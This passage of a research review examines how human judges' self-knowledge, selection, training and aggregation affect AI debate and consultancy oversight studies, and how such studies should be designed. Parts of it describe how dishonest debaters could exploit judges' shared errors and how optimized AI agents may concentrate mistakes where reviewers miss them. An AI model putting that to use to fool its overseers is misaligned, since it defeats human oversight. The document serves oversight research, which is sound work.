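Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for the same pattern among 227 radiologists, using public data from an earlier experiment. He had fewer cases per person than in the photograph study, which he also worked on, so he couldn't set half of them aside. Instead, for each patient, he calculated the radiologist's ability and calibration from that radiologist's other patients. Otherwise, an unusually poor reading would both lower the radiologist's measured ability and make the improvement with AI look larger.

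| | Photographs (Caplin and colleagues) | X-rays (Martin) |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain from AI | 6.9 points | 0.5 points |
| Change in gain if calibration is one standard deviation better, with ability fixed | +1.4 points | +0.5 points |
| Change in gain if ability is one standard deviation higher, with calibration fixed | −2.2 points | −0.7 points |

Among radiologists, better calibration predicted a larger gain from AI only when ability was held fixed. On its own, calibration was unrelated to the gain (−0.009 points, p = 0.96). Better calibrated radiologists also tended to be more accurate, and Martin's estimates imply a correlation of about 0.7 between the two scores. More accurate radiologists had less to gain from AI, which cancelled out the advantage of good calibration.

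This evidence is also weaker than that from the photographs. The calibration result was significant in the main analysis (p = 0.026), but not when Martin used expected calibration error (p = 0.24) or gave each radiologist equal weight (p = 0.054), though all three estimates pointed in the same direction. Martin had not preregistered the analysis, and the diagnoses treated as correct were the average opinions of five experts.

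#### What kind of self-knowledge mattered

Both studies measured whether people knew how often they were right overall. The hypothetical judge A, whose confidence never varies, scores as well on this measure as judge B. Neither study shows whether metacognitive sensitivity, which only B has, helps people use advice.

Overall calibration may have mattered with the photographs because nearly 80% of people were overconfident. Average confidence across the whole group exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone, and 68% of those who saw its estimates would have done better by copying them. In that situation, being well calibrated mainly meant being willing to defer to the AI.

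Li and Steyvers found experimental evidence that an adviser's sensitivity matters. They gave 110 people advice from AIs that were each right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. People reached 67% accuracy when the AI's confidence was uninformative and 78% when it separated the two almost perfectly, because they could use it to decide when to follow the AI's advice. A judge's own confidence should help with the same decision, but experimenters can't set a person's self-knowledge as easily as an AI's.

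People do use their confidence in this way, whether or not it is accurate. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people to plan events such as a camping trip and let them choose whether to see an AI's plan. People who were less confident in themselves, or more confident in the AI, were more likely to ask for it. The researchers had removed an important step from each AI plan, and people who used the plans tended to leave that step out. In a second study, with 300 people, the researchers randomly chose who received the plan, and seeing it raised people's confidence in both themselves and the AI. The researchers measured how confident people were, not how well their confidence matched their performance, so the studies can't show whether the people who asked for help were the ones who needed it.

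These results are hard to apply to oversight because all of the advisers were trying to help. In open consultancy with a reliable model, judges who know their own limits should benefit much as the participants in the photograph study did. In ordinary consultancy, where the adviser is wrong half the time, knowing that you are a poor judge is no reason to believe the consultant. Even with a helpful AI, Caplin and colleagues found that less confident people did relatively worse on photographs the AI got wrong, while more confident people did relatively worse on those it got right, because they overruled it.

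## Selecting, training and combining judges

Selecting judges for their self-knowledge only requires that self-knowledge predict good judging. Training requires more, because it has to change people's self-knowledge in a way that improves their verdicts. Caplin and colleagues' photograph study gives some support for selection, since better calibrated people gained more from an AI's advice, but it doesn't show that teaching calibration would produce the same gain.

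### What researchers select for now

Researchers already select their judges, but apparently never for how well the judges know when they are right. Khan and colleagues kept people who agreed with other annotators and explained their answers well. Rahman and colleagues picked their debate judges from consultancy judges who had engaged thoughtfully. Carro and colleagues required a 95% approval rate on Prolific and English as a first language, then excluded people who failed an attention check. Liu and colleagues required a 100% approval rate.

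Because researchers accept nearly all submissions, an approval rate can't rank judges by accuracy, let alone by self-knowledge.

Agreement with others can be a good filter or a bad one, depending on the questions. Suppose the other annotators are right 70% of the time and everyone's mistakes are independent. On two-answer questions, a candidate who is right 90% of the time will agree with another annotator on

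0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%

of them, and a candidate who is right 60% of the time will agree on 54%. The filter prefers the better judge. But suppose the questions are misleading, and the others are right only 30% of the time. The better candidate now agrees on 34% and the worse one on 46%, so the filter prefers the worse judge. Misleading questions are the ones on which an overseer most needs good judges.

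Agreement also doesn't measure confidence. If the hypothetical judges A and B gave identical verdicts, they would agree equally often with everyone else, even though only B's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

Written explanations at least help researchers see why a judge went wrong. Khan and colleagues read the transcript and explanation for every wrong verdict and recorded the causes, sometimes more than one per verdict. In debates, the most common cause, at 67%, was that the debater arguing for the right answer had chosen poor quotations. In 25% of wrong verdicts, the judge misread the debate or missed key evidence. A mistaken intuition played a part in 5%, a slip in entering the answer in 4% and bad logic in 2%.

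Judges were wrong in 12% of debates, and at most 36% of those wrong verdicts involved a mistake by the judge. Removing every such mistake would therefore have raised accuracy from 88% to at most about 92%. For the remaining wrong verdicts, a judge with good self-knowledge might still have noticed that the evidence was thin and reported low confidence.

### Whether self-knowledge lasts and carries over

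Testing candidates for self-knowledge is useful only if their scores last and carry over to new questions.

The evidence on whether the M-ratio is stable over time isn't encouraging. Its reliability was only 0.42 in Rahnev's six-day dataset, even with 400 trials per score. People's average confidence is more stable, but there is less reason to select judges on it because rescaling can correct habitual overconfidence.

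Findings conflict on whether people who monitor their own performance well on one task also do so on others. Baird and colleagues (2013) found no relation between how well people monitored their memory and how well they monitored their vision, while McCurdy and colleagues (2013) found a positive one. Mazancieux and colleagues (2020) ran a larger study, with 181 people and four tasks covering vision, two kinds of memory and executive function. People with higher metacognitive efficiency on one task tended to have higher efficiency on the others.

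Noisy measures could explain some of the conflict. Random error in two scores reduces the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first score × reliability of second score)

If both scores have a reliability of 0.42, two tasks that draw on exactly the same ability will show a correlation of only 0.42. A small study could easily miss a correlation of that size, so failing to find transfer is weak evidence that there is none.

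None of these tasks resembles reading two opposing arguments about an unfamiliar subject. A person might be able to tell when they have misremembered a word but not when a debater has left out the decisive fact. Until someone tests whether self-knowledge carries over from such tasks to debates, screening judges with debates like the ones they will judge would be safer than using a standard laboratory task.

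#### How much selection could gain

Suppose a developer tests many candidates and keeps the top fifth. If scores follow a normal curve, those people will average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean on the test. Their expected lead on the real task is smaller:

expected lead = 1.4 × (correlation between test score and self-knowledge on the real task)

In the photograph study, when people had AI advice, each additional standard deviation of calibration was associated with 1.4 points more accuracy, controlling for ability. Selecting judges with a perfect test of calibration would therefore raise accuracy by about 2 points, and using a test that correlates 0.5 with calibration would raise it by about 1 point.

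Selecting judges directly for accuracy might do slightly better. Suppose their true accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points and luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 points to scores on a 48-question test, which is about what Recchia and colleagues' results allow. Judges who scored in the top fifth would then be about 2 points more accurate than average in later work. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that a developer who only wants more correct verdicts has little reason to prefer a test of self-knowledge.

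Testing judges' self-knowledge is more worthwhile when they can pass questions they are unsure about to an expert. Judges A and B are equally accurate, so an accuracy test would not show that B works better with an expert.

### Training people to know when they are right

Training could improve calibration, which judge C needs, or sensitivity, which judge A needs, or both.

*Training for Calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) tested the effect of intensive practice. Participants gave 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after every session. They improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with three sessions had similar results.

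Such quick progress suggests that people mostly learned to use the probability scale differently. A researcher with a record of their answers could make much of the same correction by rescaling them, without training anyone. But rescaling afterward doesn't help when the judge's confidence determines what happens during the session. An overconfident judge in Michael and colleagues' debates might stop early, and rescaling their answer later would not show them the arguments they missed. Calibration training is therefore most useful in protocols that let the judge decide when to stop.

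#### A promising result and a failed replication

In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) also tried to improve sensitivity. Over eight sessions of a visual task, 29 people received feedback on their confidence ratings and 32 received feedback only on their answers. The first group's Brier scores improved relative to the second's, and the benefit carried over to new images and to a memory task. The first group's M-ratio also rose, which a change in average confidence alone should not cause.

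*Metacognitive Improvement* (Rouy et al., 2022) identified two problems with this experiment. Participants earned no reward in the first session but did in later ones, so they may have rated their confidence more carefully once the ratings affected their pay. The instructions for the confidence scale also didn't match how the researchers calculated the reward. Participants who discovered this over time would have changed their ratings to suit the reward, and the change could look like better self-knowledge.

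Rouy and colleagues corrected both problems in a preregistered conceptual replication and found moderate evidence that the training had no effect on metacognitive performance. Other differences between the experiments could have affected the result. Still, there is no good reason to expect that a few sessions of feedback will make judges better at telling their right verdicts from their wrong ones.

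#### Training forecasters

The results of training in forecasting tournaments are more encouraging. During a four-year series of tournaments on world events, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a course in probabilistic reasoning that took less than an hour. People who took it had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than those who didn't. In an earlier study of the tournaments, Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that probability training improved both calibration and resolution, the part of the Brier score that depends on how well stated probabilities separate events that happen from those that don't.

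Better probabilities after the course don't necessarily mean that forecasters learned to monitor their own minds. The course taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened before, and someone who does this will give better probabilities because they know more about the event. In forecasting, the probability is the answer, so researchers have no separate verdict whose accuracy they could hold constant.

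The distinction may matter less for oversight. A debate judge also gives a probability for each answer, and a developer would welcome better probabilities whatever their source. A debate experiment could give half its judges an hour's training in weighing evidence, including what it means when an adviser offers no contrary evidence. This would be fairly cheap, but nobody appears to have tried it.

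#### Feedback about reliance on AI

Feedback can also change how people act on their self-knowledge without improving it. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, a September 2026 experiment, participants practised fractions with an AI assistant that gave full answers only on request. Between exercises, some saw a message about how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their learning, with a prompt to reflect on how well they understood the material. Some participants also earned more points for a correct answer if they had used less help.

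The message reduced requests for full answers (odds ratio 0.47) and improved scores on a later test without AI (odds ratio 1.51). Odds ratios of that size would lower a 40% chance of requesting the answer to 24% and raise a 60% chance of solving a test question to 69%. The researchers found no evidence that the points changed either outcome.

The feedback was about how much help people had requested, not whether their confidence was justified, so people may just have decided to practise more. With only six questions, the test was also a poor way to look for a change in metacognitive sensitivity. The feedback made right answers more common, and sensitivity is undefined for participants with perfect scores, so the remaining participants might differ in kind between the groups being compared.

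Feedback that makes people rely less on AI would help judges only when they currently rely on it too much. A judge with a reliable adviser may benefit from deferring more, unlike someone learning fractions, who benefits from doing the work unaided.

#### Experience without feedback

Sinha and Pandey argue that calibration is a stable trait that work experience doesn't improve. Their evidence is the survival rate of corrections, which stayed between 98.5% and 99.4% from a bookkeeper's first week with a client to beyond the sixteenth.

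This leaves hardly any room for improvement to show, since even a bookkeeper whose corrections became perfect could gain only about 1.5 percentage points. Experience was also counted separately for each client, so someone with ten years' experience counted as new when they took on another business. A flat average doesn't show that individuals are stable, because some may have improved while others got worse. To establish that calibration is a trait, Sinha and Pandey would need to show that the same people did well in both earlier and later months.

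Their result is compatible with the training studies. Sinha and Pandey point out that ordinary work in their system doesn't supply the explicit, repeated feedback that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants received. Reviewers who never find out which of their corrections were wrong have little to learn from. Sinha and Pandey suggest such feedback, along with slower decisions, as a possible remedy for overconfident reviewers.

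Feedback may also improve people's performance on the task without changing their confidence much. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed far more silent defects after seeing their first results, but their average confidence hardly changed. A training study should therefore record skill, calibration and sensitivity separately, and test all three on new questions without feedback.

### Combining several judges' verdicts

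If developers can't find or train excellent judges, they might get better verdicts by combining ordinary ones. The classic argument is Condorcet's jury theorem. If judges are each more likely right than wrong and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. If they are each more likely wrong than right, a larger jury becomes almost certain to be wrong. For three judges who are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

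p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

Carro and colleagues applied majority voting to verdicts from their human experiments. They formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate, though each person had voted separately, without seeing the others' votes. They also tried weighting each vote by the person's stated confidence.

| | Groups right before debate | Groups right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 31 of 72 (43.1%) | 45 of 72 (62.5%) |
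| Confidence-weighted vote | 33 of 72 (45.8%) | 47 of 72 (65.3%) |

The 19-point rise under each rule compares groups before and after they read the debate, so it doesn't measure the benefit of voting. Individual accuracy in the three experiments that supplied the judges rose from about 48% to 59%. At those accuracies, independent groups of three would go from 47% to 63%, because majority voting moves accuracy further from 50%. Most of the rise therefore reflects the debate. The benefit of voting is closer to the difference after the debate between 59% for individuals and 62.5% for groups, which could be chance with 72 groups.

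Voting also did little for groups whose members shared a mistaken idea. In half the groups, most members began with the true general belief about the topic, and 30 of these 36 groups were right after the debate. In the other half, most began with the false belief, and only 15 of 36 groups were right after the debate. This was up from 7 before the debate, but still worse than chance.

#### When confidence should count

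Weighting the votes by confidence added two groups to the total, both before and after the debate. Even if those were the only two groups whose result changed after the debate, both would change in the same direction half the time by chance. The experiment therefore gives almost no evidence that weighting helps.

In theory it can help a great deal. If judges are independent and their stated probabilities are well calibrated, the best weight for a verdict given with probability p is

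log[p / (1 − p)].

One overconfident judge can make a vote weighted by confidence less accurate than a simple majority vote. If one judge is 90% sure of an answer and two others are each 60% sure of the alternative, the weighted vote picks the first judge's answer and gives it an 80% chance of being right. But if that judge is right only 60% of the time when they say 90%, the other two should win.

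Whether weighting helps also depends on whether judges are sure about the same questions. The table shows three-judge panels whose members are each right 70% of the time. Members like judge B feel sure about half the questions and get 90% of those right, and they guess on the rest.

| Panel | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Three judges like A, with the same confidence every time | 78.4% | 78.4% |
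| Three like B, each sure of a different random half | 78.4% | 85.9% |
| Three like B, all sure of the same half | 73.6% | 73.6% |

Weighting judges' votes by confidence gains 7.5 points when judges are sure of different questions, because a judge who knows the answer can outvote those who are guessing. It gains nothing when they all find the same questions easy. Before weighting votes, researchers could therefore check whether the more confident judges on a given question are also more likely to be right.

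UK AISI suggests weighting choices both within a rater and between raters, and the two methods depend on different abilities. Giving less weight to the choices a rater is unsure about helps if the rater tends to be more confident when correct. Giving less weight to poorly calibrated raters would penalize judge C and leave judge A at full weight. It would be better to rescale every rater's confidence first, using questions with known answers.

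Carro and colleagues could not use their voting data to correct for how bold or cautious each judge tended to be, because each person judged only one debate. A rating of 85 from a bold judge therefore counted for more than a 60 from a cautious one, even if both ratings meant the same thing.

#### Discussion raised confidence, not accuracy

In another of Carro and colleagues' experiments, 127 people read a debate, answered, and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator encouraging everyone to take part. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, because six people switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it. Average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1.

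Another 105 people each discussed the debate with two language models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a net gain of three people answering correctly, and their confidence rose from 71.1 to 76.1. In both experiments, people became more confident without a clear gain in accuracy, so confidence collected after a discussion may be a worse guide to which verdicts to trust than confidence collected before it.

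Earlier research had given reasons to expect more from discussion. UK AISI cites Navajas and colleagues (2018) as evidence that discussion can greatly improve a group's accuracy, and Carro and colleagues modelled their human discussions on that study. But much of the research on collective judgement concerns numerical estimates, where a group can settle on a value between its members' guesses, which isn't possible when choosing between two answers. Members of Carro and colleagues' groups had also all read the same debate, so they may have had little new information to share.

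A developer can keep the advantages of both voting and discussion by collecting independent verdicts and confidence ratings before any discussion. The original verdicts can then still be used for a vote.

Forcing judges to agree seems to make them less accurate, at least when the judges are models. When Carro and colleagues required panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). Even among panels whose majority had been given the true belief, it fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Judges in the minority gave up their answer 54% of the time, about twice as often as when the panel didn't have to agree.

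#### Juries that share their mistakes

The accuracy gain predicted by the jury theorem depends heavily on judges making independent mistakes, which is hard to arrange. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of whether answers were correct, and combined five of them into all ten possible juries of three. The best single model was right 89.55% of the time and the best jury 89.61%. Three independent judges as accurate as the best model would have reached about 97%. The leading models made mostly the same mistakes, so combining them barely improved accuracy.

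When models in *SLMJury* debated a verdict among themselves, no group did better than its strongest member working alone. This result applies to one discussion method and to right-or-wrong verdicts, and *SLMJury* notes that other methods may behave differently.

Selecting judges for agreement could cause the same problem among people. It favours candidates who make the same mistakes as the rest of the group, and a vote won't correct those mistakes. A developer who plans to use juries should prefer accurate judges who make different mistakes from one another.

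Judges' shared mistakes are worse when a debater tries to exploit them. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and argues that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Suppose a misleading argument fools each judge 20% of the time. It would fool a majority of three judges about 10% of the time if their errors were independent, but 20% of the time if they all had the same weakness.

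A debater who can search through many arguments needs only one that fools two of the three judges. Carro and colleagues' debaters argued for fixed answers and didn't search for weaknesses in particular judges, so the experiments measured how well panels do on average, not how well they hold up against a debater who looks for those weaknesses.

### Designing a protocol that tolerates mistakes

A protocol could also allow for a judge's mistakes in advance. Theorists distinguish errors whose location is known from those that could be anywhere. If people are known to misjudge a certain kind of question, developers can send those questions elsewhere. For the rest, they can assume only that errors are rare:

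Pr(the judge is wrong about x) ≤ ε,

where x is a question drawn from some specified distribution and ε is a small number such as 0.01.

One proposal builds this assumption into the rules of debate. Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute it. The full argument depends on many smaller questions that the human judge could answer. Bob may choose a rule that marks up to a fraction ε of the questions in the distribution, and whenever a marked question comes up, he may replace the judge's answer with any other.

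Bob's replacements represent mistakes the judge might make. If Alice's case depends on one answer, Bob can replace it and win. With ideal players, Alice wins only if she has an argument that holds under every possible set of errors of the permitted size. Developers would not need to know where the judge's real errors were, as long as there were few enough of them.

Bob's rule would be too large to write down because it covers every question that could arise, so the proposal uses a frozen copy of Bob from the start of the debate. For each question that comes up, the copy decides whether to reject the judge's answer and is then reset to keep its decisions consistent. Sampling other questions shows whether the copy rejects too many answers. The copy's task is difficult because it must anticipate the whole debate before it begins.

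The rule may also be too strict. Only a tiny fraction of all possible questions bear on any one topic, so Bob might be able to mark every question relevant to the debate while staying within his limit. Alice could then lose even when she is right and the judge makes no mistakes.

#### What a judge's doubts would add

A judge who can flag doubtful verdicts helps locate some of their own errors. In Khan and colleagues' debates, setting aside the less confident verdicts cut the error rate from 12% to about 6%. The error rate ε that the protocol has to tolerate would then be about half as large, provided that someone could deal with the flagged cases. A judge like A, who is equally sure of every verdict, can't reduce ε in this way, however accurate they are.

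The errors that remain are the ones the judge is confident about, and trained debaters may seek them out. Even a judge who is rarely wrong on ordinary questions could be wrong often on the unusual ones that debaters learn to raise. Suppose 6% of unflagged verdicts are wrong on ordinary questions, and training leads debaters to questions of that kind ten times as often as to the others. The share of unflagged verdicts that are wrong then becomes

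(6 × 10) / (6 × 10 + 94) = 39%.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do safety research, optimization will concentrate their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that many of these mistakes won't resemble human ones. A reviewer's sense of doubt probably depends on experience with familiar kinds of error, so it may fail on unfamiliar ones.

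Researchers should therefore measure both ε and the judge's self-knowledge on questions that trained debaters produce. They could have a larger team with more time and expertise recheck a random sample of the verdicts the judge didn't flag. If 300 such verdicts were all correct, the researchers could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1%. They would have to repeat the check as training continued, because the debaters' choice of questions would keep changing.

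## How studies should control for differences between judges

Random assignment prevents a study from giving one protocol better judges than another, except by chance, but chance differences can be large when there are few judges. If a study assigns 10 judges to each of two protocols, the groups' average self-knowledge will differ by more than half a standard deviation about one time in four. With 100 judges in each group, a gap that large would almost never occur.

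A correct standard error treats the judges as a sample of the people who might have taken part, so it accounts for chance differences between them in self-knowledge, reading skill and everything else, measured or not. A randomized study can therefore compare two protocols fairly without measuring self-knowledge. The comparison goes wrong if the researchers treat the verdicts as independent when the same few people gave them.

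Suppose each of those 20 judges gives 30 verdicts on the same questions, and accuracy is about 75% under both protocols. For J judges per protocol and n verdicts per judge, with accuracy p and a true spread between judges of τ (a standard deviation), the standard error of the difference between protocols is approximately

√(2 × [p(1 − p)/(Jn) + τ²/J]).

| True spread between judges | Standard error of the difference | False positives if the analysis ignores judges |
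|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 points | 5% |
| 5 points | 4.2 points | 10% |
| 10 points | 5.7 points | 22% |

An analyst who ignores differences between judges gets a standard error of 3.5 points in every row and will call a difference of 7 points significant. If judges vary by 10 points, two identical protocols will differ by at least 7 points in more than a fifth of studies.

Collecting more verdicts from the same judges helps only a little, because n appears only in the first term. With a 10-point spread, doubling the verdicts to 60 per judge lowers the standard error from 5.7 to 5.1 points, and more verdicts could never bring it below 4.5. Doubling the number of judges instead, with 30 verdicts each, lowers it to 4.0 points.

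These controls don't help if judges weren't randomly assigned to conditions. Michael and colleagues started their consultancies months after their debates, with a different mix of people. Standard errors don't account for such differences.

### A model with a term for each judge

Researchers can allow for judges and questions together with a mixed-effects model, which estimates some quantities as fixed numbers and others as spreads across a population. Recchia and colleagues preregistered one for their study of people checking GPT-4's answers, in which half the participants also received research questions from GPT-4:

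logit(p) = β₀ + β₁ group + β₂ timepoint + β₃ (group × timepoint) + β₄ medical + β₅ law + β₆ conlang + β₇ English + u(participant) + w(topic) + v(question) + ε

Here p is the probability a participant gave the correct answer, and logit(p) is its log odds, log[p/(1 − p)].

| Term | What it allows for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ and β₁ | Where each group started | Average log odds of about 0.15 in both, close to even |
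| β₂ | Change from first to last rating without the research questions | +1.17 |
| β₃ | Extra change with the research questions | −0.16 (p = 0.010) |
| β₄ to β₇ | Experience of medicine, law or invented languages, and native-level English | None significant |
| u | Some people generally give the right answer more probability than others | Standard deviation 0.29 |
| w | Some topics are easier than others | Too small to estimate with four topics |
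| v | Some questions within a topic are easier than others | Standard deviation 0.85 |
| ε | Everything else about one rating | – |

A change of 1.17 would take someone from 50% to 76%. The change with the research questions was about 1.01, which would take them to 73%.

Recchia and colleagues' main analysis gives weaker evidence that the research questions did slight harm than the estimate for β₃ suggests. It used a simpler method, averaging each participant's change over all 48 questions and comparing the two groups with a t-test. The gap was almost identical to the β₃ estimate, at 0.17, but the p-value was 0.09.

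The two analyses disagree because the model lets people differ in their general level, through the term u, but assumes that everyone in a group changes by the same amount between the first and last ratings. People's average changes had a standard deviation of about 0.5, while a rough calculation from the model's standard error suggests that chance would produce only about 0.3. The t-test includes this variation, so its standard error is about 0.09, compared with the model's 0.06. Adding a term for each person's rate of change should bring the model close to the t-test. The t-test is the better guide here, and the evidence of harm is weak.

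A comparison of protocols has the same problem if some judges gain more from debate than others. For studies in which each judge uses both protocols, the model needs a judge-by-protocol term:

logit Pr(verdict is right) = β₀ + β₁ protocol + u(judge) + s(judge) × protocol + v(question) + r(question) × protocol

The term s is how much more or less than average a particular judge gains from debate, and r is the corresponding quantity for a question. Leaving out s makes the estimate of β₁ look more certain than it is. Including s also lets researchers estimate how much the benefit of debate varies between judges, which they need to know before asking whether self-knowledge explains the variation. If each judge uses only one protocol, researchers can't separate s from u, because the study doesn't show how that judge would have done under the other protocol.

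These models need a lot of data. In Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment, which had four questions per person, some of the fuller models failed to converge, and the researchers reported simpler ones alongside them. A sound alternative is to calculate one number per judge and compare the group averages, and with 10 judges per group this may be the better choice from the start.

### Three ways to spend 600 verdicts

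The table compares three designs that each collect 300 verdicts per protocol, assuming that judges' true accuracy varies by 10 points and their gain from debate by 5.

| Design | Judges | Standard error | Can it measure a judge's self-knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each judge uses one protocol for 30 verdicts | 20 | 5.7 points | Roughly |
| Each judge uses both, for 15 verdicts each | 20 | 3.7 points | Roughly |
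| Each person gives one verdict | 600 | 3.5 points | No |

When judges use both protocols, a generally good judge scores higher with both, so comparing each judge's two scores cancels out differences in skill and leaves only differences in how much judges gain from one protocol over the other. However, the first protocol can affect behaviour in the second. A judge who has watched debaters expose each other's omissions may ask a consultant better questions. Half the judges should therefore start with debate and half with consultancy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the consultancies came first, so any benefit of practice went to debate. A judge also can't judge the same question twice, so researchers need two matched sets of questions and should swap which set goes with which protocol.

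Collecting one verdict per person is the most efficient design for comparing averages, because it uses so many people that a few unusually good judges hardly affect the result. Carro et al. and Liu et al. both used this design. But researchers can learn nothing about a person's self-knowledge from one verdict and one confidence rating.

A separate test taken beforehand would measure a person's self-knowledge, but a single verdict would still be a very noisy measure of how well they judge. Suppose true accuracy varies by 5 points, self-knowledge correlates 0.5 with it, and the test has a reliability of 0.5. The test score would then correlate only about 0.04 with whether the verdict was right, and a study would need nearly 5,000 people to have a good chance of detecting that correlation.

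Having many judges doesn't make up for having few questions. Liu and colleagues' 369 participants judged 68 dialogues, but these came from only four detective stories, so the results may not hold for other stories. In Recchia and colleagues' model, questions varied about three times as much as people did.

### What adjustment can and can't do

Researchers often try to correct for differences between judges by adding a measured trait to the model. The share of judge variance that this removes is

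(correlation between trait and accuracy)² × reliability of the measure.

If a trait correlates 0.5 with accuracy and its measure has a reliability of 0.5, adjusting for that measure removes 0.25 × 0.5, or 12.5%, of the variance in accuracy between judges. With a 10-point spread between judges, this would lower the standard error in the first example from 5.7 to 5.5 points. A perfect measure of the same trait would lower it to 5.2. Spreading the same 600 verdicts over 40 judges would lower it to 4.7 without any measure of the trait.

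Adjustment also works poorly in studies without random assignment, where it is most needed. A study that reports having "controlled for metacognition" with a short test still has much of the bias from differences in metacognition. Suppose that, with the same 10-point spread, the debate judges happen to average half a standard deviation higher in true self-knowledge, which adds 2.5 points to debate's apparent advantage. Adjusting for the noisy measure would remove only about half of that, and would not correct for other differences between the groups.

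If a study aims only to compare protocols more precisely, pre-testing judges' accuracy is likely to be more useful than testing their self-knowledge. A pre-test of twenty verdicts on similar debates would remove about half of the variance between judges if the true spread in their accuracy is 10 points, or about a fifth if it is 5.

Carro and colleagues' data show what even one earlier answer can do. Before reading anything, the consultancy group was right 51% of the time and the debate group 41%. Afterwards, debate was ahead by 9 points. Comparing each group's gain instead puts debate ahead by 19, which overcorrects because of regression to the mean. A compromise is to compare people who started from the same place:

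| First answer | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 34 of 38 (89%) | 23 of 41 (56%) |
| Wrong | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

If 46% of each group had started with the right answer, as in the two groups combined, these rates would give 60% right after debate and 48% after consultancy. The 12-point gap has a standard error of about 7 points, so the data are still compatible with no difference. All of the gap comes from people who started with the right answer, who often abandoned it during consultancy. People who started with the wrong answer did slightly better after consultancy than after debate.

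That calculation can't correct for differences in pay. Consultancy participants earned an average of £11.48 an hour and debate participants £16.93, partly because Carro and colleagues changed the pay during the study. If better pay attracted more careful people, or made people more careful, some of debate's advantage is due to the higher pay.

### Measure first, then run the protocol

A first answer is a fair thing to adjust for because the protocol can't have affected it. Confidence afterwards is different. Suppose 100 people judge under each protocol, and debate works by turning some doubtful cases into clear ones:

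| | Confident verdicts | Unsure verdicts | All verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 48 of 60 right (80%) | 20 of 40 right (50%) | 68% |
| Consultancy | 32 of 40 right (80%) | 30 of 60 right (50%) | 62% |

Debate raises accuracy by 6 points. But under both protocols, confident judges are right 80% of the time and unsure judges 50%, so adjusting for final confidence removes the effect that the study set out to find and makes debate appear to do nothing. The adjustment can also bias results in the opposite direction. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, consultancy made people much more confident but no more accurate, so matching judges on final confidence would compare debate judges who had found good reasons with consultancy judges who had merely been persuaded.

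Calibration and metacognitive sensitivity have the same problem if researchers calculate them from the verdicts under study. *Can we trust the judge?*, an informal proposal, suggests calculating d′ and meta-d′ from judges' ratings of each claim in a debate, and those ratings have the problem too. They might show how a protocol affects judges, but they can't show what the judges were like before they used it.

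Recchia and colleagues gave their preliminary participants four reasoning tests after the main task. Accuracy on the main task correlated weakly with numeracy (0.25) and with a test of logical syllogisms (0.15), but not detectably with the other two tests. This is one of the few attempts to relate a separately measured trait to performance in an oversight experiment, and the correlations are respectable given that each person answered only four questions. However, test scores did not significantly predict results once the researchers added them to their regression models. The order of the tasks is also a problem, because spending half an hour being misled by a chatbot may change how someone approaches the tests. That probably wouldn't affect numeracy much, but it could easily affect confidence, so a test of self-knowledge has to come before the main task.

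### Deciding in advance whom to exclude

Excluding people after they have gone through the protocol can undo random assignment. Carro and colleagues' attention check came after the debate or consultancy and concerned its subject matter. They excluded people who failed the check or finished too quickly, which removed up to about a quarter of those recruited. If more people skim a dull consultancy than a lively debate, the people who remain in the consultancy group will be unusually diligent, and the comparison will make consultancy look better than it is.

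They also deleted some responses at random where too many people held the same general belief. Random deletion doesn't favour either side, but weighting the responses would have balanced the groups without throwing data away.

Liu and colleagues preregistered that they would exclude people who failed a comprehension or attention check, but they did not specify the checks. They also excluded 29 people for reading faster than 400 words per minute, a limit that was not in the plan. The study's reading page let people move on at 600 words per minute, so participants could be excluded for reading at a speed the page allowed. Liu and colleagues disclose the change. Excluding 29 people is unlikely to explain a main effect with p = 0.002, but it could easily affect the link between confidence and siding with the biased debater (p = 0.048).

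Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment did better. Its preregistered rules excluded anyone who averaged less than two minutes per question or got more than three comprehension questions wrong, and the researchers recruited replacements. But participants who also had to read arguments for both answers were less likely to fall below two minutes, so the time rule was stricter for the group without that extra reading. Screening people before assigning them to a protocol is safer. The main analysis should then include everyone assigned, and a second analysis should apply the exclusions to see whether they change the results.

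A study of individual judges must also ensure that each judge is the same person throughout. Recchia and colleagues allowed substitutes in their main study, and at least one participant handed the task to someone else. Substitution does little harm to a comparison of averages, but in a study of individuals it would pair one person's self-knowledge with another person's verdicts.

### A study that could test the hypothesis

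In its research agenda, UK AISI asks for small trials to improve the experimental design of human oversight studies. A small trial could pilot the following study, but the full study would have to be fairly large.

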